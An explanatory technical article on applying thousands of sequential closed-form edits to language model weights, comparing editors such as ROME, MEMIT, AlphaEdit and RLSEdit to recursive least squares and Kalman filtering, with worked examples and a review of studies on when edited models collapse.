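# The Long-Run Stability of Language Models Under Thousands of Sequential Closed-Form Edits

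## What is a closed-form edit, and why apply thousands of them?

Model editing means changing particular facts inside a trained language model without retraining it. A language model stores what it learned from its training text in its weights, which are large matrices of numbers, and some of what it learned is wrong from the start or goes out of date. Retraining to fix this is expensive. Simple facts, such as which city a building is in, can instead be changed by using a formula to calculate an update to one weight matrix and adding it to that matrix. Such an update is called a *closed-form edit*. The formula gives the exact solution of a least-squares problem (finding the matrix that minimizes a sum of squared errors), whereas ordinary training approaches a solution in many small steps.

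A single closed-form edit generally works as intended. When thousands are applied in sequence, each to the matrix left by the previous one, many models eventually lose both the edited facts and their general command of language, a failure researchers call collapse. Engineers met similar long-run failures decades ago in recursive least squares and Kalman filtering, two methods that keep correcting an estimate as measurements come in. The arithmetic of a long run of edits is close to that of these methods, so their known failures may help explain collapse.

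### A matrix that works as a memory

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and feed-forward layers process each token separately. A feed-forward layer has two matrices. The first expands the incoming vector, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the expansion is typically to four times the original width. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry, and the second matrix, W, returns the result to the original width. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, W turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600.

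Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a store of key-value pairs, in which each hidden unit is one memory. In this view, a unit's weights in the first matrix respond to some pattern in the text, and its weights in the second add something to the output. The researchers sampled 160 units from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each unit most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every unit, such as fragments ending in a time range.

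Editing methods use a coarser reading, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The whole vector that enters W is the key k, and the whole output Wk is the value v. W is then a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972 in which one matrix stores many pairs, provided that Wk is close to v for each of them. All the pairs share the same entries of W, so no single entry holds a fact. A matrix with 6,400 columns can match at most 6,400 independent keys to arbitrary values exactly. Beyond that, W can generally only fit the pairs approximately, by least squares, and writing a new pair generally changes the outputs for old keys a little.

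The same team chose the layer by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the fact, then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered it. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had the largest early effect at the last token of the name, averaging 6.6 percentage points against 1.6 for attention at the same token. This way of choosing a layer is disputed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between causal localisation and editing. The dispute matters little for long-run stability, because the algebra is the same whichever layer W comes from.

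### One edit in two stages

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) uses the false statement "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore" as an example of an edit. Given the prompt "The capital of Malaysia is", the edited model should continue with "Singapore".

The first stage finds the pair (k, v) and changes no weights. For the key, the editor runs several short texts ending in "Malaysia" through the model and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. For the value, it replaces W's output at that token with a trial vector, then adjusts the vector by gradient descent, which reduces the error in small steps, until the model predicts "Singapore". The original recipe allows at most 20 steps. It also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Malaysia is a", so that the model still treats Malaysia as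 a country.

The second stage changes W so that it returns v when it receives k. It needs only the pair (k, v) from the first stage and the *residual* r = v − Wk, the difference between the target and what the matrix returns for k. After the first edit, W in this formula could mean either the original weights or the weights as edited so far, and the two choices behave differently.

Applying the formula is the quick part of an edit, and much of the time goes to searching for v by gradient descent. When Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues stopped the gradient descent early, the total time per edit fell by 39 to 76 per cent.

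### The objective and its solution

The second stage has to satisfy two demands at once. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, call the combination the preservation-memorisation objective:

$$\min_{\hat W}\;\; \lambda\,\|\hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0\|_F^2 \;+\; \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|_F^2$$

Here W₀ is the matrix before the edit and Ŵ is the matrix after it. The columns of K₀ are keys whose outputs should not change, and the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values. The double bars with the subscript F stand for the sum of squared entries. The first term measures the damage to old outputs, the second measures the error on the new facts, and λ sets their relative weight.

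Write Ŵ = W₀ + Δ and set the derivative to zero. The result is a linear equation for the change Δ:

$$\Delta\,(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}) = (V_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^{\top}$$

Calling the bracket on the left A and the matrix of residuals R gives the closed form:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}A^{-1}$$

A is the *Gram matrix*, a weighted sum of each key times its own transpose. For a single fact, the change reduces to Δ = r gᵀ, where g = A⁻¹k is the *gain*, the vector that turns the residual r into a weight change. The edit also shifts the output for any other key k′ by r times the overlap gᵀk′, so it does harm exactly where other keys overlap with its gain.

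Nobody has the keys a model used in training, so K₀ has to come from a proxy. Meng, Bau and colleagues collected 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text and averaged their outer products into a matrix C. Editors then replace the preserved part of A with λC. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, λ sets how strongly the old associations hold relative to the new ones. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives 15,000 as a typical value, which in effect gives the old associations the combined weight of 15,000 average keys, while each new fact has the weight of one.

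The three editors that matter most for long runs are variations on this objective.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the causal-tracing paper, insists that the new fact fit exactly. It minimises the first term subject to Ŵk = v, which gives

$$\Delta = r\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, keeps the second term as a squared error, which allows a partial fit. For a single fact, its change points in the same direction as ROME's but is shorter. It closes a fraction s/(1+s) of the residual, where s = kᵀ(λC)⁻¹k measures how unusual the key is. In GPT-2 XL with λ = 15,000, s averages about 0.43 over ordinary text, so an edit to a typical key would close only about 30 per cent of the residual. The keys of proper names are presumably rarer, so edits to them would close more.

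Exact and partial fit perform almost equally well on single facts. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli tested both editors on one layer with 1,000 separate facts, and the overall scores were 89.57 and 89.51 on GPT-2 XL and identical on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They also derived EMMET, a version of ROME that fits a whole batch of facts exactly.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It starts at the lowest and divides the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited. It recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because changing a lower matrix changes the inputs to the higher ones.

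AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, drops the preservation term and restricts where the change may go. It decomposes K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in key space, each with an eigenvalue recording how heavily the preserved keys use it. Only directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 stay open to editing. With Π for the projector that removes everything outside those directions, and K_p for the keys of earlier edits, the change is

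$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\Pi\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}\Pi + K_1K_1^{\top}\Pi + I\big)^{-1}$$

If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, the preserved outputs could not change at all. Because they are small but not zero, the sampled keys are very well protected, while protection for other keys depends on how well the sample represents them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) also note in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the editor computes the projector only once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee covers only the keys sampled at that time.

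ROME and AlphaEdit correspond to opposite extremes of the same objective. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate weight on each term of that objective. Letting the weight on the new facts go to infinity recovers ROME and EMMET. Letting the weight on the preserved keys go to infinity confines the change to directions those keys don't use, as in AlphaEdit.

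The K_p term is also new in AlphaEdit, and for long runs it may matter as much as the projector. An editor that includes earlier edit keys in A is *history-regularised*. Plain MEMIT, applied repeatedly with the same λC, is *history-agnostic* because the formula for the tenth update has no term for the first nine. The literature describes MEMIT inconsistently. Fang and colleagues give a "MEMIT" formula for sequential use that contains K_p, while Liu and colleagues class MEMIT as history-agnostic. Suresh and Hariharan wrongly omit C from both ROME and MEMIT and conclude that MEMIT has no term to protect old knowledge, although the original derivations include one.

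### One fact, a batch, a stream

An editor can insert one fact, solve for many at once as a *batch*, or make changes in a *stream*, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch with 98.9 per cent success and almost no loss of fluency, so the number of facts alone is not what breaks a model.

Editing a model repeatedly is harder than making all the edits in one batch, but new facts arrive over time. The MEMIT paper gives as examples search models that keep up with breaking news and user feedback, and companies that want a model to have specialised knowledge of their work. The number of edits grows quickly, partly because each edit works in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Liu and colleagues point out that redoing the whole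 batch each time a fact arrives would mean storing every earlier pair. The ROME paper presents its method as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale change.

An *edit* is one fact, while an *update* is one change to the weights and can include many edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues apply 10,000 edits in batches of 100, which makes 100 updates. ROME would need 10,000 updates for the same facts, and MEMIT would need one if it edited them all in a single batch. Fang and colleagues use the term differently, calling a whole batch of 100 facts one "edit". Every update introduces rounding error, and every edit adds new keys to the Gram matrix, so two experiments with 10,000 edits each can differ a hundredfold in the number of times they introduce rounding error while adding the same number of keys. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always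 Better?* (2024) varies the batch size when editing Llama-3.

### How researchers score an edited model

Most papers report three scores. *Success* (also called efficacy) measures whether the model gives the new answer when asked about the edited fact. *Generality* (generalisation, or paraphrase score) measures whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded. *Locality* (specificity, or neighbourhood score) measures whether other facts stayed the same. Almost all papers compute these scores on two benchmarks, CounterFact and zsRE, whose tests differ more than the shared score names suggest.

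| Score | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Success | New object is more probable than the true one | New answer is the model's top prediction |
| Generality | Same test on two reworded prompts | Same test on a reworded question |
| Locality | True object is still more probable than the new one, on ten prompts about similar subjects | Top prediction is right on an unrelated question |

CounterFact, released with ROME, has 21,919 records. The fact to insert is always false, so that an editor isn't credited with something the model would have predicted anyway. Its locality prompts are deliberately close to the edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, for example, a locality prompt might be about the Louvre. zsRE is an older question-answering set of real facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues warn that its locality score detects damage poorly, because a random unrelated question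 is seldom close to the edit. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, the score stayed between 23.2 and 24.9 for every editor they tried.

CounterFact scores can also mislead, because they compare two probabilities, and a model producing noise will favour the right one about half the time. After 10,000 sequential ROME edits to GPT-J, success, generality and locality were all within half a point of 50 per cent. These scores are at chance level, though they could be misread as half the edits working. zsRE has a stricter test of success. For ROME on Llama-3 after 2,000 edits, Fang and colleagues report success of 64 per cent on CounterFact and 2 per cent on zsRE.

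None of these scores is computed on running text, so researchers also use generation entropy, which measures how varied the word pairs and triples in the output are. It drops when a model starts repeating itself, and can reveal problems with an edit that scores well on the other measures. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 facts by ordinary training, success reached 99.4 per cent while entropy fell from 622 to 294. CounterFact also has a consistency score, which compares generated text with Wikipedia articles, but it is less reliable. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama-3 almost exactly (99.25 against 98.90), but they got a consistency of 3.44 where the original paper reports 32.40, and could not find the cause.

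When edits arrive in a stream, the timing of a test matters as much as its content. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measures success and generality over all edits up to the current round, and locality against the original model rather than the model one round earlier. If only the newest batch were tested, an editor could score perfectly every round while erasing the previous batch. Papers on long streams usually add tests of general ability, such as sentiment classification or the multi-subject exam MMLU, because a model can retain its edits for a while after its other knowledge and abilities begin to decline.

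### The older relatives

Recursive least squares fits a linear relationship to data that arrive one measurement at a time, without refitting from scratch. It keeps a current estimate and a matrix recording how certain that estimate is in each direction. A new measurement moves the estimate far in directions where certainty is low and barely at all where it is high. The Kalman filter does the same for a quantity that may be changing, such as the position of an aircraft, and lowers the recorded certainty between measurements to allow for the movement. In an editor, the inverse of the Gram matrix similarly steers each change towards directions that the stored keys rarely use.

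Such filters can develop three well-known problems when they run for a long time. In numerical drift, small rounding errors from each step add up until the estimate differs noticeably from the one exact arithmetic would give. In loss of conditioning, the gap between the certainty matrix's strongest and weakest directions grows so large that solving with the matrix turns tiny errors into large ones. In windup, a filter that gradually discounts old data receives no new data in some direction, so its uncertainty there grows without limit and the next measurement in that direction throws the estimate far off.

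## When is a stream of edits the same computation as a recursive filter?

A stream of closed-form edits is recursive least squares if the Gram matrix includes the key of every earlier edit and each residual is the difference between the target and the output of the *current* weights. In exact arithmetic, the edits then produce the same weights as solving for all of them at once.

In this equality, "all the edits" means the keys and targets that the run actually used. An editor that searches for its targets on an already edited model will generally find different ones than it would have found on the original model, so it solves a different batch problem. Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other about AlphaEdit, largely because of this difference in targets.

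### From the batch solution to a single step

After t edits, the batch weights minimise

$$J_t(W)=\operatorname{tr}\big[(W-W_0)A_0(W-W_0)^{\top}\big]+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|Wk_i-v_i\|^2$$

Here A₀ is the preserved part of the Gram matrix (λC in MEMIT), and the first term is the same penalty on changed outputs as in the preservation-memorisation objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W_tA_t=W_0A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_ik_i^{\top},\qquad A_t=A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^{\top}$$

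Compare this with the same equation one edit earlier. The right-hand side has grown by vₜkₜᵀ, and the rest of it equals Wₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁. Replacing Aₜ₋₁ with Aₜ − kₜkₜᵀ and multiplying by the inverse of Aₜ leaves

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+r_t\,g_t^{\top},\qquad r_t=v_t-W_{t-1}k_t,\qquad g_t=A_t^{-1}k_t$$

The algebra requires the residual to be computed with the current weights. The earlier targets drop out of the update, so an editor must keep W and A but can discard the old facts.

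Inverting Aₜ from scratch for every edit is slow. The Sherman–Morrison identity avoids this by giving the new inverse of a matrix after the addition of one outer product. Writing P for the *covariance matrix* A⁻¹,

$$P_t=P_{t-1}-\frac{P_{t-1}k_tk_t^{\top}P_{t-1}}{1+k_t^{\top}P_{t-1}k_t},\qquad g_t=\frac{P_{t-1}k_t}{1+k_t^{\top}P_{t-1}k_t}$$

kₜᵀPₜ₋₁kₜ is the measure s of how unusual a key is from MEMIT's formula. Here P also reflects earlier edits, so their keys count as familiar too. For a batch of keys, the Woodbury identity gives the corresponding update.

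### Two edits by hand

A matrix with one row and two columns illustrates the step. Let W₀ = (0, 0) and A₀ be the identity. The first edit has the key (1, 0) and the target 1, and the second has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the target 0. The edits interfere because their keys overlap heavily and their targets differ.

For the first edit, s = 1 and the gain is (0.5, 0), so the weights become (0.5, 0). The output for the first key is now 0.5, halfway to its target, because A₀ gives the old output the same weight as the target. P now has 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal, so the first weight is harder to change than before, while the second is as easy to change as it was.

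At the second key the current weights return 0.4, so the residual is −0.4. Here s = 0.68 and the gain is (0.4, 0.6)/1.68, or about (0.238, 0.357). Multiplying by the residual and adding gives W = (0.405, −0.143). To check this against the batch solution, solve for both edits together:

$$W=(1,\,0)\begin{pmatrix}2.64&0.48\\0.48&1.36\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=(0.405,\,-0.143)$$

A history-agnostic editor resets A₀ to the identity before the second edit. Its gain is (0.4, 0.3), which points along the new key, and the weights end at (0.34, −0.12). The first edit's output falls from 0.5 to 0.34, whereas the recursive editor kept it at 0.405. However, the history-agnostic editor's output for the new key is 0.2, slightly closer to the target than the recursive editor's 0.238. The recursive editor changed the first edit's output less because its gain put more of the change on the second weight, which the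 first edit had not used.

### The same step as a Kalman filter

In the standard form of the Kalman filter, set out by Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, a doctoral thesis, the hidden state θ and the measurement y follow

$$\theta_t=F_t\theta_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad y_t=H_t\theta_t+e_t$$

The process noise u adds random changes to the state, and e is the measurement error. The filter first applies F to its estimate and adds the covariance of u to its uncertainty. It then adds the gain times the *innovation*, the measurement minus its predicted value, to the estimate.

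If the state is constant, F is the identity and the process noise is zero, so the forward step changes nothing. This leaves only the correction, which is recursive linear regression. In the simplest case of the batch equivalence, the starting estimate is zero and the uncertainty is constant and equal in every direction. The thesis states that the final recursive estimate then matches ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on the whole dataset.

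An editor differs only in its starting point:

| Kalman filter | Closed-form editor |
|---|---|
| State θ | One row of W |
| Regressor H | Key k, as a row |
| Measurement y | The matching entry of the target v |
| Starting estimate | The same row of W₀ |
| Starting covariance P₀ | Inverse of the preserved-key matrix A₀ |
| Information matrix | Gram matrix A |
| Innovation | Residual on the current weights |
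| Variance of the measurement noise | 1, since each new fact has a weight of one |
| Process noise | 0 |

Each row of W is a separate filter, but all the rows receive the same keys, so they share one covariance matrix, P. In GPT-2 XL, there are 1,600 filters with 6,400 unknowns each, and P is 6,400 by 6,400.

AlphaEdit fits the table if P₀ is changed to the projector Π, which has a variance of 1 in the directions open to editing and 0 in all others. The filter then gives AlphaEdit's formula. It treats its initial estimate as exact in every direction that the preserved keys use heavily, so no later measurement can change the estimate there.

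Although the computations match, editing doesn't satisfy all of the Kalman filter's assumptions. The filter assumes that some true state produced the measurements, but editing has no such state, and every CounterFact target is false by design. The least-squares solution is still correct, but P no longer describes how wrong the estimate is. P also depends only on the keys, so if the targets became absurd halfway through a run but the keys stayed the same, P would keep shrinking at the same rate.

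Zero process noise also causes a problem when facts change. Suppose an editor with A₀ = 1 writes the target 1 for some key and later writes 0 for the same key. The filter treats these as two noisy readings of one constant and settles on 1/3. When a head of state leaves office, however, the newer answer should replace the older one. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the batch-equivalent approach to contradictory edits like these.

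### Repeated MEMIT is a filter that keeps resetting

The history-agnostic rule is also a recursive filter, though an odd one. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, describe a family of filters in which the Gram matrix can lose information as well as gain it:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}-F_t+k_tk_t^{\top}$$

Here F is a *forgetting matrix*, not the state-transition matrix F of a Kalman filter. Setting it to zero gives plain recursive least squares. Setting it to kₜ₋₁kₜ₋₁ᵀ removes the previous edit's key before adding the new one, so A is always A₀ plus a single key's outer product. This is MEMIT applied one fact at a time, which keeps the current estimate but discards the information about its certainty accumulated from earlier edits.

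Lai and Bernstein also give the cost function that such a filter minimises, in which forgetting enters with a minus sign. For repeated MEMIT, the extra term is

$$-\sum_{i<t}\|(W-W_i)k_i\|^2$$

where Wᵢ is the matrix just after edit i. The editor gets credit for moving an old edit's output away from where that edit had left it. In the two-edit example, minimising this cost does give (0.34, −0.12).

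Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that resetting can severely damage a model even with AlphaEdit's projector, which is meant to protect the model's other knowledge. They wanted Llama-3 to retain only the newest CounterFact edit, so they left the earlier edit keys out of the formula. The model then produced strings of brackets and place names, and its score on SST, a sentiment test, fell from 0.831 to zero. When they put back the terms for preserved keys that AlphaEdit leaves out, the SST score was 0.846.

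They argue that the small errors from dropping these terms add up over a run, and conclude that AlphaEdit's stability doesn't come from its projector. The experiment shows that the projector isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show how much the projector helps an editor that also keeps its history.

### RLSEdit

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, start from the filtering side. Their editor, RLSEdit, treats the whole stream as one growing least-squares problem:

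$$\min_W\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i-V_i\|_F^2+\lambda^2\|W-W_0\|_F^2+\mu^2\|WK_0-V_0\|_F^2$$

The first sum covers every edit so far. The λ term penalises any change to the weights, even one that leaves the outputs for all known keys unchanged. The μ term penalises changed outputs on a set of preserved keys, which the paper calls the anchor. MEMIT's λ corresponds to μ² here, and MEMIT has no penalty on weight changes themselves. In the notation of the derivation above, A₀ = λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ. The λ²I term makes A₀ invertible even if the preserved keys don't span every direction.

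The algorithm inverts A₀ once, before the stream begins. For each new batch of u keys Kₜ with targets Vₜ, it then does the following:

1. Compute F = PKₜ and the small matrix H = I + KₜᵀF, which has only u rows and columns.
2. Update the covariance: P ← P − FH⁻¹Fᵀ.
3. Compute the residuals on the current weights: E = Vₜ − WKₜ.
4. Update the weights: W ← W + E(FH⁻¹)ᵀ.

The editor factorises H into triangular matrices, which are easy to solve with, instead of inverting it explicitly. For small batches, the number of operations per edit grows as d_k²u + d_kd_vu, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value, and doesn't depend on how many edits came before. A direct implementation of AlphaEdit takes on the order of d_k³ operations per edit. In Llama-3-8B, where keys have 14,336 entries and values 4,096, editing a single fact takes roughly 3 trillion operations with AlphaEdit and 260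 million with the factorised method, ignoring constant factors.

Recursion also saves time for editing methods whose objectives differ from RLSEdit's. Liu and colleagues derive a similar recursion for AlphaEdit, and another for MEMIT that they timed over 10,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B. Repeated inversion takes about three seconds per edit across five layers, or 8 to 10 hours in total, on top of about 8 hours for finding the keys and values. With the recursion, the whole run took 9 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. The recursion used about 1 GB of additional memory. In float32, it is less accurate than repeated inversion, which matters for rounding error.

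Wang, Lyu and colleagues also tracked the fitting error on the current edit and both penalties over 10,000 edits, and all three stayed lower for RLSEdit than for AlphaEdit or MEMIT. RLSEdit minimises the total of these quantities, so the low values mostly confirm that the recursion works. They are weaker evidence that these are the right quantities to minimise.

Both of RLSEdit's penalties are soft, but putting infinite weight on the anchor term or on selected past edits would prevent the corresponding outputs from changing.

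### The batch-equivalent operator

Liu and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. They took MEMIT's batch solution as the definition of the best possible edit and looked for a sequential rule that reproduces it at every step. With MEMIT's usual weight of one on each new fact, and with Δ for the total change since W₀, their rule is

$$\Delta_t=\Delta_{t-1}+\big(r^{0}_t-\Delta_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}A_t^{-1},\qquad r^{0}_t=v_t-W_0k_t$$

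The rule is the recursive least squares step from the start of this section, written with a residual r⁰ that uses the *original* weights. Subtracting Δₜ₋₁kₜ from r⁰ gives vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ, the residual on the current weights.

Their algorithm differs from others in that it keeps a copy of W₀ and computes all its inputs, the keys and residuals, from the original model, no matter how many edits have been made since.

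They then add two dials, each running from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_t=\Delta_{t-1}+\big(r^{0}_t-\beta_2\,\Delta_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}A_t^{-1},\qquad A_t=A_0+\beta_1\sum_{i<t}k_ik_i^{\top}+k_tk_t^{\top}$$

β₁ sets how much of the editing history goes into the Gram matrix. β₂ sets how far the residual allows for what earlier edits have already done to the output at this key. Liu and colleagues identify (1, 1) with batch-equivalent editing, (1, 0) with history-regularised editing and (0, 0) with history-agnostic editing. Settings in between, such as β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, give intermediate editors.

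They give no name to the fourth corner, (0, 1), but it is the history-agnostic rule from the two-edit example, which ignores old keys and still measures its residual on the current weights. In that example, the corners come out as follows:

| β₁, β₂ | Final W | Output for key 1 (target 1) | Output for key 2 (target 0) | Value of the batch objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (0.405, −0.143) | 0.405 | 0.238 | 0.595 |
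| 0, 1 | (0.340, −0.120) | 0.340 | 0.200 | 0.606 |
| 1, 0 | (0.500, 0) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.660 |
| 0, 0 | (0.500, 0) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.660 |

With β₂ = 0, the second edit changes nothing. Its residual is computed from the original weights, which already returned 0 for the second key, so the residual is zero even though the first edit has since moved that output to 0.4.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a single weight starts at 0 with A₀ = 1, and we write the target 1 for the key 1 three times, recursive least squares gives weights of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The (1, 0) rule gives 0.5, 0.83 and 1.08, because it computes every correction from the original error of 1 instead of the error that remains after earlier edits. Over a long stream, the same flaw lets the weights keep growing.

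### Does AlphaEdit match the batch solution?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the updates from sequential AlphaEdit add up exactly to the one-time solution for the same edits. They extend the proof to history-regularised MEMIT and to any choice of projector. Liu and colleagues class AlphaEdit as history-regularised, put it at (1, 0), and report a wide gap between it and batch editing.

Both derivations are correct, but they use different residuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measure the residual on the current weights. They also use the same target Vₜ in the sequential and one-time formulas, so they assume in the proof that the target doesn't depend on earlier edits. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues measure the residual in the history-regularised rule on the original weights. If they measured it on the current weights instead and kept the targets fixed, the (1, 0) rule would become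 the (1, 1) rule.

Fang and colleagues define AlphaEdit's residual as V₁ − WK₁, where W is the matrix just before the edit, so AlphaEdit is recursive least squares when the targets are fixed.

The paper's derivation of the formula rests on a doubtful assumption, that earlier edits hold exactly (WK_p = V_p), and therefore drops the leftover errors on those edits. Soft fitting doesn't produce exact edits, and in the two-edit example the first output reached only 0.5 when its target was 1. The formula is still correct because, at the previous optimum, the pull of the old edits towards their targets exactly balances the pull of the penalty back towards W₀. An editor that added back only the old errors would upset that balance and no longer match the batch solution.

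### Where the targets come from

We still have to check whether the targets stay fixed, because the formula for the weight change doesn't determine this. If the gradient search for a target runs on the edited model, the target can depend on earlier edits, since the search starts from the edited matrix's current output, computes gradients through the edited weights, and stops when the edited model's prediction is good enough.

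In the second edit of the example, the original model would have given a target of 0, but the edited matrix returns 0.4. If the search for a target starts there and stops at 0.1, where the model already gives the desired answer, the residual is −0.3 and the weights end at (0.429, −0.107). This is still an exact batch solution for the targets 1 and 0.1, but nobody could have known the second target before making the first edit. In filtering terms, the measurement now depends on the filter's own estimate.

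This also gives β₂ a concrete meaning. Let v⁰ be the target that the original model would have produced, and suppose the recomputed target absorbs part of the shift that earlier edits have caused at the new key:

$$v_t=v^{0}_t+(1-\beta_2)\,\Delta_{t-1}k_t$$

Substituting this into the ordinary recursive step gives exactly the β₂ rule of Liu and colleagues. β₂ is 1, and the editor is batch-equivalent, if the search finds the same target wherever it starts, and 0 if the search always adds the same push to whatever the matrix returns. In the example above, it is 0.75. Real searches may not follow such a simple pattern, but an editor whose formula gives (1, 1) can behave more like (1, 0) just because its target depends on where the search starts.

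Liu and colleagues write in their derivation that "no assumptions are introduced" to establish the equivalence. They are more careful when stating its limitations, where they require the keys and residuals that define the objective to stay fixed throughout. Their algorithm meets this requirement by extracting both from W₀. They also note that keys and residuals can grow along with the edited weights as a model nears collapse, which can only happen if an editor takes them from the edited model. So at least some of the history-regularised runs they compare against probably recomputed their targets.

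As written, RLSEdit takes the full stream of keys and targets as input and computes its residuals with the current weights, so it is exactly recursive least squares. An implementation that collected each key-target pair only when its edit came up would run the same four steps on different data.

SimIE is harder to classify. Guo, Guo and colleagues designed it to let standard editors handle long streams of edits (*Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor*, 2025). They argue that research on standard and lifelong editing had developed separately, and SimIE is meant to connect the two.

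According to Liu and colleagues, SimIE multiplies a standard editor's proposed weight change by the key to get a residual, then passes that residual through the recursive step. Its Gram matrix is the identity plus the edit keys, so the filter initially updates the weights equally easily in every direction and has no term for the model's existing knowledge. SimIE's derivation depends on that identity term. The step also subtracts the shift from earlier edits, which is correct if the proposed change represents a residual on the original weights. If the standard editor has already measured its residual on the edited model against a fixed target, the subtraction counts that shift twice.

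Guo and colleagues derive SimIE under two assumptions. They show that if only one fails, the solution is still either nearly optimal or stable against the disturbances of sequential editing, but if both fail, it must trade optimality against stability. In their experiments, standard editors with SimIE performed about as well as specialised lifelong editors. Liu and colleagues say SimIE performs worse than AlphaEdit in practice, which they attribute to approximation errors and the spread of those errors across layers.

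An editor can use a Sherman–Morrison recursion without being a least-squares filter. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-ORE, an editor for models that take both images and text as input, and describes its update rule as recursive least squares. M-ORE updates a covariance-like matrix with the Sherman–Morrison identity, but it multiplies that matrix by the gradient of an editing loss. It has no target vector or residual, so there is no batch of key-value pairs whose least-squares solution it could match.

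Keys can change as well as targets. When an editor changes only one layer, the key for a given text stays the same, because it depends only on what comes before W. But if the editor changes several layers, a change in layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5, while the Gram matrix for layer 5 still protects the old keys, which the model may no longer produce. Filtering engineers call a version of this the errors-in-variables problem, in which the regressors contain errors. Lai and Bernstein note that when those errors correlate with the measurement errors, least squares generally stays biased however much data arrives.

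Liu and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to a single layer, or to several layers with independent objectives. The guarantee doesn't cover MEMIT's standard recipe, which recomputes the keys after editing each layer. They report that their editor still performs well with that recipe, sometimes better than the batch solution, although the two no longer match.

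## After how many edits do models collapse?

Published figures range from fewer than 100 edits to more than 10,000, and much of that variation is due to the editing method. When edits are applied one at a time, ROME and MEMIT ruin most models within 1,400 edits, often far sooner, while AlphaEdit keeps Llama-3 stable for roughly 3,000. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit left a Qwen model largely intact but a Llama model badly damaged. Studies also differ in batch size, model, dataset and scoring, so their raw numbers aren't directly comparable.

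### Gradual forgetting, then sudden

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied CounterFact edits one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits the model retained. They also tested the models on four language tasks (sentiment, paraphrase detection, inference and grammatical acceptability) with 200 examples each.

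With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded until somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts. Meanwhile, the answers to neighbouring facts shifted, the model forgot a slowly growing share of earlier edits, and its task scores fell. Then one update erased nearly all the earlier edits and the ability to do any of the four tasks, and new edits began to fail as well. GPT-J edited with MEMIT went through the same two phases over a run of 2,000 edits, but the sudden phase began at about 1,400. It had also forgotten only about a third as many edits as with ROME.

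The researchers called the update that broke the model a *disabling edit*, and tested whether it was harmful by itself or only after the edits before it. They did this by applying the same edit first, to a fresh copy of the model. With ROME, it broke the fresh copy too, and moved the weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary edit. ROME's breaking point in this study therefore depended mostly on how soon a disabling edit came up by chance. MEMIT's disabling edit did not break a fresh copy, so its breaking point of 1,400 edits is better evidence about accumulated damage.

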